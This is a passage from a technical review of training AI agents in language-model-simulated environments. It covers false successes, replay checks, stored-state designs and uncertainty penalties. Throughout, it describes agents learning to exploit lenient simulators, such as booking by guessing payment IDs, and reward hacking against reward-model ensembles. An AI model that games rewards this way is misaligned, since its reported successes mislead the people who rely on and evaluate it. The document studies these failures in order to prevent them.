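|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning in simulation | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The agent trained in simulation did better, but by only a few tasks. The scores are consistent with test sets of 51 and 55 tasks, which would make the difference two tasks in the first set and about three in the second. With 51 tasks, a score near 65% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The simulation-trained agent also led on the three-program tasks throughout training, but this is weak confirmation because successive checkpoints of the same agent were tested on the same tasks.

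The result is therefore reasonable evidence that simulation did no serious damage here, even with one model in both roles, but poor evidence that simulation is better than reality. OfficeBench may also have been a favourable case, because its simulator had the task's test data and an instruction to reject invalid actions.

Li and colleagues explain the advantage with a case study. When an action fails in the real OfficeBench, the agent gets a short, fixed error message. The simulator gave more detailed feedback, for instance that a proposed appointment overlapped with a lunch break. The agent then changed its plan and earned the reward.

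In this example, the simulator still rejected the action but, unlike the real software, also explained why. An agent that rarely succeeds can learn more from such an explanation than from a rejection alone. It could also come to depend on these explanations, although the test scores show no sign of this. One example can't establish that better error messages caused the difference.

Reinforcement learning in simulation improved scores less on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, raising Qwen2.5-7B's average from 40.1 to 42.8 and Qwen3-8B's from 49.3 to 51.0. There was no comparison with real training because τ²-bench always needs a simulated customer.

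Fine-tuning on simulated episodes had a much larger effect, raising Qwen2.5-32B from 36.9 to 58.9, above GPT-4o's 54.2. But GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote the episodes, including the agent's side, so the smaller model was also learning from stronger models' choices. The gain doesn't show how accurate the simulated tool responses were.

#### Simulated episodes in place of real ones

An earlier version of *From Word to World* reports a more controlled comparison. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 successful episodes from either the real environment or the simulator. The same agent collected both sets, and simulated episodes counted as successes if the simulator labeled them successful. The two sets worked equally well in SciWorld, and the simulated set was competitive in WebShop.

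The simulated set could easily have contained false successes, since nobody checked the episodes against the real environment. There may have been few, because the agent that collected the episodes had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and stronger agents tend to produce fewer false successes. It is not known whether simulated episodes from a weaker agent would have worked as well.

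#### DreamGym and WebWorld

Chen and colleagues' simulator is part of a training system called DreamGym. They report that agents trained with reinforcement learning on synthetic experience alone matched agents trained with GRPO and PPO in real environments where such training was practical. Real training is hard to run on WebArena, a benchmark of working copies of websites, and there DreamGym beat every method they compared it with by over 30%.

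They also trained an agent on synthetic experience before continuing in the real environment. This warm start improved the results further and needed far fewer real interactions than ordinary training. It also guards against false success, because a shortcut learned in simulation stops earning rewards once real training begins. It can't help if no real environment is available for training.

DreamGym's results are among the most favourable for simulated training, but they come from environments its simulator had learned from. Xiao and colleagues note that it learned from recordings of WebArena and WebShop. Equal final scores also don't show that the simulator made no lenient errors, because a greater variety of practice tasks could have offset their effect.

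WebWorld's developers acknowledge that it is overly optimistic. Xiao and colleagues had an agent browse simulated websites with a vague goal, such as booking a flight to some destination. A language model then turned each episode into a specific task, which the agent attempted in simulation. Only successful attempts went into the training data. They fine-tuned two models on 8,000 such episodes and tested them on WebArena and on MiniWoB++, a collection of short browser tasks.

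| Agent | MiniWoB++ before | MiniWoB++ after | WebArena before | WebArena after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.4% | 59.3% | 9.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.9% | 63.2% | 15.1% | 24.3% |

These gains are well above the reported standard errors of at most about two points. On WebArena, the smaller model more than doubled its success rate, so an optimistic simulator can produce useful training data.

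The smaller model gained only 3.6 points on shopping sites, compared with 18.3 on a copy of Reddit. Invented order confirmations may not explain the difference, because the larger model gained 8.6 points on the same shopping sites. The study also made no comparison with training on 8,000 real episodes or on simulated episodes that had passed a replay, so we don't know how much WebWorld's bias toward success reduced these gains.

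#### A better simulator, a better agent

The experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents, varied the simulator and kept the agent the same. *Qwen-AgentWorld* used a small number of real episodes to create 4,000 simulated environments for jobs such as scheduling, sorting email and managing files. It then trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in these environments with reinforcement learning, basing the reward on a written checklist that described each task's required outcome.

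| Simulator used in training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| No simulated training | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B, trained to simulate | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The agent gained 1.3 points on one benchmark and nothing on the other when it trained with the general model as simulator, compared with 4.3 and 7.1 points when it trained with the specialised simulator. OpenClaw wasn't among the specialised simulator's training environments, so the simulator wasn't just repeating pages it had seen before.

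This is good evidence that the quality of a simulator affects what an agent learns. It doesn't show which aspect of quality mattered. The general model may have accepted more invalid actions, or it may have lost track of files, written unrealistic responses or rejected valid actions. The team didn't replay the episodes or report a false-acceptance rate for either simulator. (In a separate tool-use experiment, the team found that planned difficulties in the simulation helped more than simulation without them.)

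The agent trained in the general model's simulation hardly improved, but it didn't get much worse. The earlier experiments with faulty answer checkers showed that a consistently exploitable reward can cause a collapse. The papers on these simulator experiments don't report one, although researchers may be less likely to publish a training run that failed.

### How gains and false successes coexist

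Much of what an agent learns in simulation doesn't depend on every action having the right outcome. For example, it learns how to format a tool call, where to find a search box and in what order to do things. These skills carry over to real environments even if the simulator sometimes lets the agent book a seat on a cancelled flight.

Here is a made-up example with 1,000 booking tasks:

| | Before training | After training |
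|---|---|---|
| Simulated successes | 150 | 400 |
| Of these, real successes | 100 | 210 |
| False successes | 50 | 190 |
| False-success rate | 33% | 48% |

If the agent solves no other tasks in the real system, its real success rate more than doubles, from 10% to 21%. A benchmark would rightly show a large improvement. But the benchmark alone wouldn't show that the number of false successes almost quadruples, or that an agent trained with accurate responses might have reached 28%.

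A simulator can help an agent compare actions even if it is unreliable over a whole task. Huang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B propose five actions at each step in WebShop, look at a simulated result for each and choose the best. This raised the agent's real success rate from 14.5% to 24.0%, even though the original simulator they used had a pairwise ratio of only 0.345 for this agent. To help with such choices, the simulator only has to make the better action look better often enough. The agent then acts in the real store and sees the response, so an error in the simulation doesn't carry over into the rest of the episode.

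The most direct way to separate useful learning from exploitation would be to save the agent at regular intervals during training and replay each version's simulated successes. If the agent is exploiting the simulator, the false-success rate should rise, or at least stay high, while simulated success improves. Replay also counts harmless inventions as failures, so someone would have to check which failures came from shortcuts such as guessed payment IDs. Testing each saved agent in the real environment would show whether it had begun to use those shortcuts there.

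Measuring how much the false successes harm training would require two runs with the same starting agent, tasks and number of episodes. One run would keep the simulator's rewards unchanged, and the other would use replay to identify false successes and remove their rewards. The OfficeBench comparison is fairly close to this, but it also changed the wording of every response, so it can't isolate the effect of false rewards. Measuring the effect of missing practice with errors would require a separate test that includes errors such as payment timeouts in real tasks and records how often the agent recovers.

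None of these studies measures the false-success rate during training. Li and colleagues plot benchmark scores at different training steps, which shows whether the agent is improving in the real environment but not how many of its simulated successes are false. The replay studies compare finished agents of different strengths. Measured by direct attempts, the false-success rate in TextWorld falls from 100% for the weakest agent to 0% for GPT-5. But those agents had never trained against the simulator or had the chance to learn its weaknesses, so false success may not decline in the same way as an agent trains.

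## Preventing false success with rules, stored state and planned errors

Replay finds false successes after they happen. Developers can also try to prevent them by making success depend on more than a language model's written confirmation. A program can check the call, a database can hold the facts, or the developer can decide in advance which actions will fail.

### Checks before and after generation

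Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Simulate to Generalize*, describe SimSAT, a system from Apple that produces training episodes for agents. The tools belong to 65 fictional apps, and a language model simulates their responses. Several checks surround the model:

1. A program compares the call with the tool's documentation. If an argument is unknown, missing, of the wrong type or out of range, the agent gets a fixed error message and the model never sees the call.
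2. Otherwise, the model writes a response. Its prompt contains the documentation, the agent's task, the customer's details, the date and the earlier calls to the same app.
3. A program checks that the response has the documented format for either a success or an error.
4. If the call only reads data, the same model acts as a judge and checks the response against the documentation and the earlier calls.
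5. A rejected response goes back to the model with the reasons. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the system abandons the episode.
6. Once the agent reports that it has finished, a different model judges the whole episode three times. The episode enters the training data if most verdicts are positive.

The call for the cancelled Chicago flight passes the first check because every argument is well formed. A guessed payment ID in the right format also passes. The fourth check is the one best suited to catching an unjustified confirmation, but it skips calls that change data. Lee and colleagues reason that checking the format of the response to such a call is enough because the response is usually a simple acknowledgement, and that judging these calls would double their cost. But an invented confirmation would also pass the format check.

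The prompt instructs the model to return an error when earlier calls make an action clearly infeasible. For example, if the agent has already looked up a flight and seen that it is cancelled, the model should reject the booking. If the model accepts it, the final judge may notice the contradiction. But if the agent never looked up the flight, nothing in the transcript contradicts a successful booking. The episode then gives the agent an example of booking without checking, even though one could argue that the flight is running because a fictional app has no real airline behind it.

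The agent finished 18,682 of 25,729 simulated tasks. The final judge discarded 5,176 of the finished episodes, which left 13,506 for training. Human reviewers disagreed with the judge on eight of 100 accepted episodes and two of 100 rejected ones. They read the same transcripts as the judge, so they too could have mistaken an invented confirmation for a real one.

In a separate test on 1,000 successful episodes, a judge model rated 96.0% of 26,716 simulated responses as valid. Of the 469 responses that depended on an earlier change to the data, it rated 88.7% as valid. The 1,000 episodes average about 27 calls each, so if errors were independent, only about a third of the episodes would have none.

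Lee and colleagues fine-tuned seven small models on this data and tested them on OfficeBench and on AppWorld, an executable set of nine everyday apps with 457 tools. All seven improved on both benchmarks. The table shows the success rates of the strongest model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Training data | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | OfficeBench, two programs | OfficeBench, three programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
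| None | 25.2% | 15.4% | 68.6% | 46.4% |
| SimSAT without earlier calls in the simulator's prompt | 58.7% | 45.1% | 71.8% | 50.4% |
| Full SimSAT | 74.5% | 65.4% | 79.2% | 60.0% |

The middle row comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. This one left the earlier calls out of the simulator's prompt, so the simulator could not keep track of changes. The full version did better for every model on every test, but about two thirds of the gain on AppWorld's normal tasks remained without the earlier calls. A simulator can therefore contradict itself and still produce useful training data.

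The argument check, the consistency judge and the final filter have no such ablation, so we don't know how much they contribute. Much of the gain also comes from imitating GLM-5.1, the agent in the training episodes, which completes 86.5% of AppWorld's normal tasks. Removing GLM-5.1's written reasoning from the data lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on those tasks by 18.4 points.

### A database behind the tools

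*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language model with code that handles every tool call and state transition. GPT-5 writes this code in advance. For each environment, it invents an application such as an online shop, lists ten tasks for it, designs a SQL database, fills the database with sample records and writes Python tools that read and change them. If the code crashes, GPT-5 gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. This produced 1,000 environments, which have an average of 35 tools and cost about 57 cents each.

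*Agent-World* (2026) describes a similar design, but the databases come from an agent that searches the web for real data on each topic.

In an airline environment of this kind, the booking tool can look up the Chicago flight, find that it is cancelled and return an error without writing a reservation. The database itself can reject a reservation for a flight number that isn't in the flights table. But it won't reject one for a cancelled flight, because that flight is still in the table, so GPT-5 has to write the line of code that checks the status.

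The database also helps determine the reward. A program compares the database's contents before and after the episode, and a judge model reads the comparison together with the transcript. Wang and colleagues trained agents of three sizes with GRPO in these environments and, for comparison, trained agents on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 simulating the responses. They also tested a version that kept the database but showed the judge only the transcript. The scores below are for BFCLv3, a benchmark of tool calls, and τ²-bench.

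| Benchmark and agent | Before training | GPT-5 as simulator | Database, judge sees transcript only | Database, judge also sees database changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3, 4B | 54.9 | 55.5 | 51.9 | 64.5 |
| BFCLv3, 8B | 53.8 | 52.5 | 55.5 | 65.9 |
| BFCLv3, 14B | 61.3 | 67.7 | 65.4 | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench, 4B | 15.8 | 13.7 | 15.7 | 22.6 |
| τ²-bench, 8B | 26.4 | 31.3 | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| τ²-bench, 14B | 36.7 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 39.0 |

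The full version beats the simulator in all six rows. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because code keeps the state consistent. But when the judge saw only the transcript, the database version beat the simulator in just two rows. Most of the advantage may therefore come from checking what the agent changed, rather than from more accurate responses along the way. This reading is tentative, since small differences between training runs could be chance.

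Using the program without the judge also worked less well. The 8B agent scored 60.0 on BFCLv3 and 29.6 on τ²-bench. Wang and colleagues explain that rigid checks can fail an agent because of a fault in the environment.

### Rules in a specification

Developers can also write the rules down and have a language model apply them. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests agents on simulated iPhone tasks using a system called Agent-as-a-World, in which a single text file defines the environment. The file lists the starting state, the available actions, what each action changes and what it returns. It also contains rules that the agent can't see, for example that headphones connect only if they have been paired. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone based on this file.

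For the airline, the file would contain the Chicago flight's status and a rule that a booking fails unless the status is "available". The simulator would then have both facts it lacked in the original example, much like the models to which Liu and colleagues gave the state and the tool's code.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter report 98.6% consistency for their simulator, based on running identical action sequences several times and comparing the resulting states. This measures repeatability, so a simulator that made the same error every time, such as selling a ticket for a cancelled flight, would score 100%.

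Trace2Env, the system from Long and colleagues, checks each state change against rules it infers from logs. A language model compares successful and failed actions in the logs, and a difference between them can suggest a precondition. Long and colleagues replayed the simulated episodes in the real environments, which gives a minimum for the false-success rate.

| Environment and simulator | Simulated success | Replayed success | False-success rate |
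|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompted model | 97% | 3% | At least 97% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 88% | 85% | At least 3% |
| SciWorld, prompted model | 92.5% | 45% | At least 51% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 87.5% | 60% | At least 31% |

This is the most direct evidence that stored state and rules can reduce false success, but the ALFWorld result may be largely due to one invalid command. In a published example, the agent tried to "put" a tissue box somewhere, although the game only accepts "move". The prompted model confirmed the placement and continued from there. Trace2Env correctly responded that nothing had happened, and the agent later found the valid command through the game's help. If the agent made this mistake in most episodes, it could explain most of the failures, and a list of permitted commands would have prevented them.

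Long and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately in seven other environments, scoring the general accuracy of single responses. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulator, plain prompting scored 69.5. Adding the stored state and the checking program, but no knowledge from the logs, raised the score only to 70.8. Putting the knowledge from the logs into an ordinary prompt gave 74.4, and the full system scored 75.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from the knowledge of how the environment behaves. The score doesn't measure rejected actions separately, so the checks may do more to prevent leniency than these figures suggest.

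### Missing and mistaken rules

The table compares what the three designs can catch in the booking example.

| Problem | Argument check alone | Database and tool code | Written specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date is missing | Caught | Caught if the tool checks its arguments | Caught if the model follows the definition |
| The flight doesn't exist | Missed | Caught if the tool looks it up or the database requires a match | Caught if the file lists all flights |
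| The flight is cancelled | Missed | Caught if the code checks the status | Caught if the file has the status and the rule, and the model applies them |
| The payment ID isn't in the customer's profile | Missed | Caught if the code checks the profile | Caught if the file has the profile and the rule, and the model applies them |

(Gecko's argument check goes beyond format, but it still missed about a third of the errors of meaning.)

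Code enforces only the rules its author wrote into it. Two judge models examined 100 of Wang and colleagues' environments, and one found at least one bug in 74% of them and the other in 83%. In a manual inspection, 44% of the bugs were attributed to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle, such as values outside the permitted range. Presumably, some of these bugs cause a crash and others let a call succeed when it should fail. A false success may be worse in code than in a language model, because code makes the same mistake every time, and a model in training learns to exploit repeatable errors most easily.

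Logs also have gaps. If nobody in the logs tried to book a cancelled flight, Trace2Env has no example from which to infer the rule against it. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator can only be as faithful as the logs allow.

Sometimes it isn't clear what the right rule is. In *OccuBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated professional tasks with several language models. In one task, an agent had to process the return of a damaged product, and the order record gave a return window of 30 days. With GPT-5.2 as the simulator, the return failed because the product had arrived in 2023 and the simulated date was in 2026. Hu and colleagues count this as an invented rule, since the task's specification didn't require a date check. But a real shop might well have rejected the return, in which case the specification itself was too lenient.

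GPT-5.2 also made errors that are harder to defend. It invented two empty rooms in an emergency department and left a listed specialist out of a staff roster. Eight agents completed an average of 29.3% of the tasks when GPT-5.2 simulated the environment and 67.9% when Gemini 3 Flash did. The tasks had been created and checked with Gemini 3 Flash, which probably gave it an advantage.

A specification can therefore guarantee at most that a simulator follows it. In their survey of text-based world models, Li and colleagues note that each project verifies generated environments in its own way and that there is no general standard for what makes an environment correct.

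### Errors by design

Even an accurate booking rule doesn't give the agent practice with a payment timeout. Someone has to plan for the timeout to happen.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen team planned such difficulties for agents that use tools. The team took real episodes in which a strong agent had completed a task, as confirmed by an automatic check, and wrote a simulator prompt from each one. The prompt contained the tool definitions and a summary of the hidden state, such as database contents, permissions and which services were available. It also specified how to respond at each turn, including which errors to inject and which results to withhold, and the final state required for the task to succeed.

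The team then trained the same 35-billion-parameter agent by reinforcement learning, with and without these instructions, and tested it on Tool Decathlon and MCPMark, two benchmarks that run real software.

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| No simulated training | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Simulation without the instructions | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| Simulation with the instructions | 36.1% | 33.8% |

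Simulated training achieved little without the instructions, but with them the agent gained 12.3 points on MCPMark, or about 16 of its 127 tasks. It improved most on tasks with files, databases and Notion, slightly on WebArena's websites, and not at all on tasks with GitHub or with Playwright, a browser-automation tool.

The improvement may not come from a less lenient simulator. In the airline example, the simulator's instructions could specify that the Chicago flight is cancelled, that the payment service will time out once, and that the task is complete only when both legs are booked. The first instruction prevents a lenient transition, the second adds an error that the simulator would otherwise skip, and the third keeps it from marking the task complete too early.

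But the experiment changed all these things at once, along with the response formats and the amount of information in each result. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes the poor result without instructions to a lack of grounding, which fits the idea that missing state causes errors. The planned difficulties may also have helped by making the tasks harder. Separating these explanations would take further runs, such as one with only the hidden state and one with only the planned errors, with the false-acceptance rate measured in each.

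#### Fictional worlds for search agents

A simulated search engine can also teach the agent false facts about the real world. The Qwen team avoided this by building 1,000 openly fictional environments, each around a database of 300 to 500 rows. One contains a ranking of smartphones sold in 2029, with real brands but invented models. Database queries supplied the correct answers, and a language model then wrote questions to match.

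An invented phone is harmless here because the database defines what is true. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) makes the related argument that the accuracy of a weather tool's simulated forecast for Seattle matters less than whether the agent picks the right tool, enters the right city and date, and reads the answer correctly. This argument works for facts that the agent only has to report, but not for whether an action is allowed. If a fictional airline's database lists a flight as cancelled and the simulator sells a seat on it anyway, the agent learns the same bad habit as before.

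The 35-billion-parameter agent's score on WideSearch, a benchmark of real web searches, rose from 34.0 to 50.3 after training in these worlds. The score combines how many of the required facts the agent found with how many of its answers were correct. A 397-billion-parameter agent improved from 70.1 to 74.0. The smaller agent also outscored one trained with a live search engine, which reached 45.6 in the first 60 training steps.

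#### Learning to expect trouble

By design, the simulated search engine left full answers out of its result summaries, so the agent learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 per task to 4.0. The agent trained with the live search engine went down to 1.5, because real summaries often contained enough information.

The extra reading probably helped on WideSearch, which rewards complete answers, but it could waste time and money on a simple question. The habit comes from a rule the developer invented, so a planned difficulty can also teach the agent something untrue about the real environment.

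In *OccuBench*, Hu and colleagues added planned errors to their simulator's prompt, though they did this to test agents rather than train them. Nine agents completed 67.5% of the tasks on average without faults, 62.6% when some calls returned visible errors such as timeouts, and 53.4% when some responses were silently incomplete. Agents would therefore probably benefit more from practising with silent faults than with visible ones.

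All of these faults were temporary, so retrying eventually worked. An agent trained only on such faults could learn to repeat any call that fails. Retrying is pointless if a flight has been cancelled, and it could charge the customer twice if a payment went through just before the timeout. Training would also need permanent errors, errors that leave the outcome unclear, and many episodes in which nothing goes wrong.

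## Whether uncertainty penalties catch false success

A written rule prevents a false success only if somebody thought to write it. An uncertainty penalty doesn't require knowing the rule. It lowers the reward for simulated steps that are estimated to be unreliable, so the agent has less reason to take them. The idea comes from research on simulated robots.

### Pessimism in 2020 and 2021

The setting was offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything in the real environment. One approach is to train a simulator on the recordings and then train the agent inside it. The simulator gets less accurate as the agent moves away from the recorded behaviour, and no real experience corrects its mistakes.

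Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the reward $r$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the simulator's error for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the price of that error. The agent can still take a risky action if the reward is worth the deduction.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) trains four simulators from different starting weights and compares their predictions. If any two predictions differ by more than a threshold, the action counts as unknown. The simulated episode then moves to a state called HALT, where it stays and collects a large negative reward.

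A year later, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, did without an error estimate. COMBO trains a value function, a network that estimates how much reward will follow an action, and lowers the value of actions that are more common in simulation than in the recordings. In the idealised version, each update subtracts

$$\beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a) - d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)},$$

where $\rho$ is the action's share of simulated steps, $d$ its share of recorded steps, $d_f$ its share of the mixed training data, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose an action makes up 10% of simulated steps but 0.1% of recorded ones, and the training data is half of each. The deduction is then $0.099/0.0505 \approx 1.96$ times $\beta$. An action that is equally common in both loses nothing.

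The COMBO paper compared the three methods on tasks that differ from the recorded ones, such as making a simulated cheetah jump when the recordings show only running. The "no penalty" column gives the MOPO paper's results for MBPO, the method that MOPO adds its penalty to.

| Task | No penalty | MOPO | MOReL | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah jumps (score) | 2,971 | 4,017 | 3,229 | 5,309 |
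| Ant runs at an angle (score) | 14 | 2,531 | 2,660 | 2,777 |
| Robot arm closes a door (success) | – | 65.8% | 42.9% | 98.3% |

On the standard D4RL benchmark, MOPO also beat MBPO in 11 of 12 settings. Kidambi and colleagues observed that without pessimism, an agent's real performance could drop quickly after a few hundred updates, much like the booking agent's performance when it gradually switches to guessing payment IDs. With pessimism, the agent improved almost steadily, and its simulated score never rose far above its real one.

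Penalties therefore work in this field, but they have a drawback. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reproduced MOPO's penalty for a walking robot. A larger penalty weight $\lambda$ narrowed the gap between rewards in the learned simulator and a physics simulator, but it also lowered the reward the agent reached in the learned simulator. Some researchers have since moved away from explicit penalties, as the title of *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) suggests.

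### MOPO's guarantee and its condition

MOPO comes with a proof that would settle the matter if its condition held. Write $\eta_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ for the total reward that an agent $\pi$ can expect in the real environment, and $\eta_{\text{pen}}(\pi)$ for its total in the simulator after the penalty. Then

$$\eta_{\text{real}}(\pi) \ge \eta_{\text{pen}}(\pi).$$

An agent that scores well after the deduction must do at least as well in reality, so false successes couldn't inflate its score.

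The proof starts from the difference between an agent's total reward in simulation and in reality, which is a sum over the simulated steps. Each term is how much more the simulated next state is worth than the real one, and is at most a constant times the distance between the simulated and real probabilities of what happens next. If $u$ is at least as large as that distance and $\lambda$ is at least as large as the constant, the penalty removes at least as much reward as the simulator added by mistake.

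The condition is therefore

$$\text{distance}\big(\hat T(s,a),\, T(s,a)\big) \le u(s,a) \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

with $\hat T$ the simulator's transition probabilities and $T$ the real ones. Nobody can verify this from recordings alone, because the recordings don't contain the real response to an action that no one tried.

In practice, Yu and colleagues trained several simulators, each predicting a range of outcomes, and used the largest predicted standard deviation as $u$. They acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees" and that $\lambda$ should be larger if $u$ underestimates the error. The COMBO paper later tested the estimate on the cheetah and ant tasks and found that it predicted the simulator's true error poorly.

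Choosing $\lambda$ is also awkward. The COMBO paper notes that researchers commonly tuned such settings by running agents in the real environment. A developer who built a simulator because they couldn't access the real booking system can't tune $\lambda$ this way.

### Five simulators that agree

When the airline agent guesses a payment ID instead of looking it up, the guess works 5% of the time in the real system. Suppose five simulators put its chance of success at 0.90, 0.92, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.90, for an average of 0.902 and a standard deviation of 0.013. If the standard deviation is used as the penalty, with $\lambda = 1$, the guess still scores 0.889, far more than the 0.60 that the careful route scores before any penalty.

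MOPO's condition would require a much larger deduction, because the simulated and real chances of success differ by 0.852, about 64 times the estimate of 0.013.

Suppose a customer wants to pay partly with a travel certificate. This is valid and works 90% of the time, but it is rare in the recordings, and the simulators estimate its chance of success at 0.95, 0.40, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.70.

| | Guessed payment ID | Travel certificate |
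|---|---|---|
| Real success | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Average simulated success | 0.902 | 0.64 |
| Standard deviation | 0.013 | 0.25 |
| Reward after penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.889 | 0.39 |
| Reward after penalty, $\lambda = 64$ | 0.05 | −15.5 |

The simulators already scored the wrong action above the right one, and the penalty nearly doubles the gap. Raising $\lambda$ enough to bring the guess's score down to its true value also gives the valid payment an extremely low score.

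MOReL's rule fails in the same way. The largest gap between any two simulators is 0.04 for the guess and 0.65 for the certificate, so with any threshold between these values, the rule accepts the guess and halts the valid payment.

MOPO's own uncertainty estimate measures the spread of outcomes that each simulator predicts, rather than the disagreement between simulators. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, that spread is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The penalty would reduce the guess's score by 0.32, to 0.58. If the simulators correctly give the careful route a 60% chance, the penalty reduces its score by 0.49, to only 0.11. The guess still scores higher because the penalty is largest where success is really uncertain.

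COMBO has the best chance of catching the guess, because it doesn't depend on disagreement between simulators. If competent agents rarely guess payment IDs, the recordings contain few guesses, and COMBO lowers the guess's value as the agent in training begins to rely on it. But a guess is hard to recognise, because the booking call looks the same whether the agent copied the ID or made it up. The only sign is the missing lookup earlier in the history. COMBO would also lower the value of using the travel certificate if the agent used it more often than agents in the recordings do.

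GRPO complicates the effect of a penalty because it uses only the differences between rewards within a group of attempts and divides them by the group's standard deviation. If every success earns 0.889 instead of 1 and every failure earns 0, the advantages don't change. But when all eight attempts in a group succeed, the advantages depend entirely on small differences in the penalty. If four attempts lose 0.010 and four lose 0.015, their advantages are +1 and −1, and the agent learns to prefer whatever the simulators agree on slightly more. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* subtracts the group's average but skips the rescaling, which would keep small deductions small.

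### Unfamiliarity and shared bias

The example works because the five simulators are wrong together. One can split the prediction of simulator $i$ into three parts:

$$\hat p_i = p + b + e_i,$$

where $p$ is the real chance of success, $b$ the error that all simulators share, and $e_i$ the error peculiar to one of them. For the guessed ID, $b$ is about 0.85 and the $e_i$ are around 0.01. Disagreement measures only the $e_i$. Adding more simulators of the same kind measures them more precisely and leaves $b$ where it was.

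Disagreement among simulators with different starting weights can reveal that an input is unfamiliar, because they have no data to pull them toward the same answer. But disagreement isn't a dependable signal. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) warns that uncertainty estimates based on a simulator's predictions can stay overconfident on unfamiliar actions, and proposes a simulator that learns how much evidence supports each prediction.

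A shared bias may also come from training the simulators on the same recordings with the failures removed. It may also come from giving them the same prompt, which leaves out the customer's profile, or the same instruction to treat a doubtful argument as valid.

An ensemble would be a strong safeguard if its simulators' errors were independent. In the earlier example, a simulator has a 10% chance of reliably accepting each of 20 shortcuts. With five simulators, the chance that all five accept at least one shortcut in common is about 0.02% if their errors are independent and 88% if they share every error.

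Language models seem to share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. This agreement was higher for models from the same developer or with the same architecture. It was also higher among more accurate models, so replacing weak simulators with strong ones may make the ensemble less diverse.

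*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models miss a question, they choose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so when the majority was wrong, at least one model usually disagreed with it.

That suggests using the lowest prediction instead of the average. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes this rule for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and explains that it works as long as at least one member of the ensemble doesn't overestimate. In the booking example, all five members overestimate, and the lowest prediction is still 0.88. A larger and more varied ensemble might include a member that doesn't, but it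 would also reject more valid calls. If each of 15 simulators independently rejects 5% of valid calls, only 46% of valid calls get past all of them.

The closest experiment also comes from reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) trained language models against ensembles of reward models. The ensembles reduced reward hacking, and those whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But some kinds of hacking survived because every member made similar errors. A developer who runs one simulator five times, or fine-tunes the same base model five times, would probably get less protection than these ensembles gave.

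### Errors that a visual simulator reveals

The best evidence that errors can be predicted comes from video. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a simulator with 350 million parameters on recordings of 200 simulated control tasks, ranging from robot arms to Atari games. Its errors clustered in situations that were rare in the recordings, especially near the edges of the recorded behaviour.

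They developed three warning signals, none of which requires a correct answer for comparison:

- how much a predicted frame changes when the system decodes it into an image and encodes it again;
- how much the prediction still moves during the later steps of generating it;
- how much predictions differ when only the random seed changes.

Each signal, adjusted for scene motion, had an absolute correlation of about 0.80 with the real prediction error across 9,000 held-out clips.

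In one kind of failure, which resembles a lenient transition, the simulator ignores the action and predicts the same plausible future whatever the agent does, as if a booking went through with any payment ID. To detect this, Hansen and Wang shuffled the actions among clips. If the prediction error barely grew, the simulator was ignoring them. The three signals identified these cases with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89. AUROC is the probability that a case with the failure gets a stronger warning than a case without it, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

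There is also some evidence that sparse data causes the errors. When Hansen and Wang continued training but sampled every task equally often instead of in proportion to its footage, predictions depended more on the action and became more accurate.

The AUROC looks less impressive as support for a penalty. The labels seem to apply to whole tasks, since one of the comparison measures is the number of recorded frames per task, which can't distinguish two actions within a task. A penalty has to distinguish the booking with the guessed ID from other bookings at the same airline. The amount of motion in a scene scored 0.80 by itself, so part of the result may only reflect that busy scenes are harder to predict. Hansen and Wang caution that they tested one fairly small simulator, and only on simulated control tasks.

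### Are invalid actions unfamiliar to a language model?

Invalid actions are rare in many training sets because developers filter out failures. Training on some failed calls made Guo and colleagues' simulator much better at predicting other failed calls, which fits the idea that missing data is the problem.

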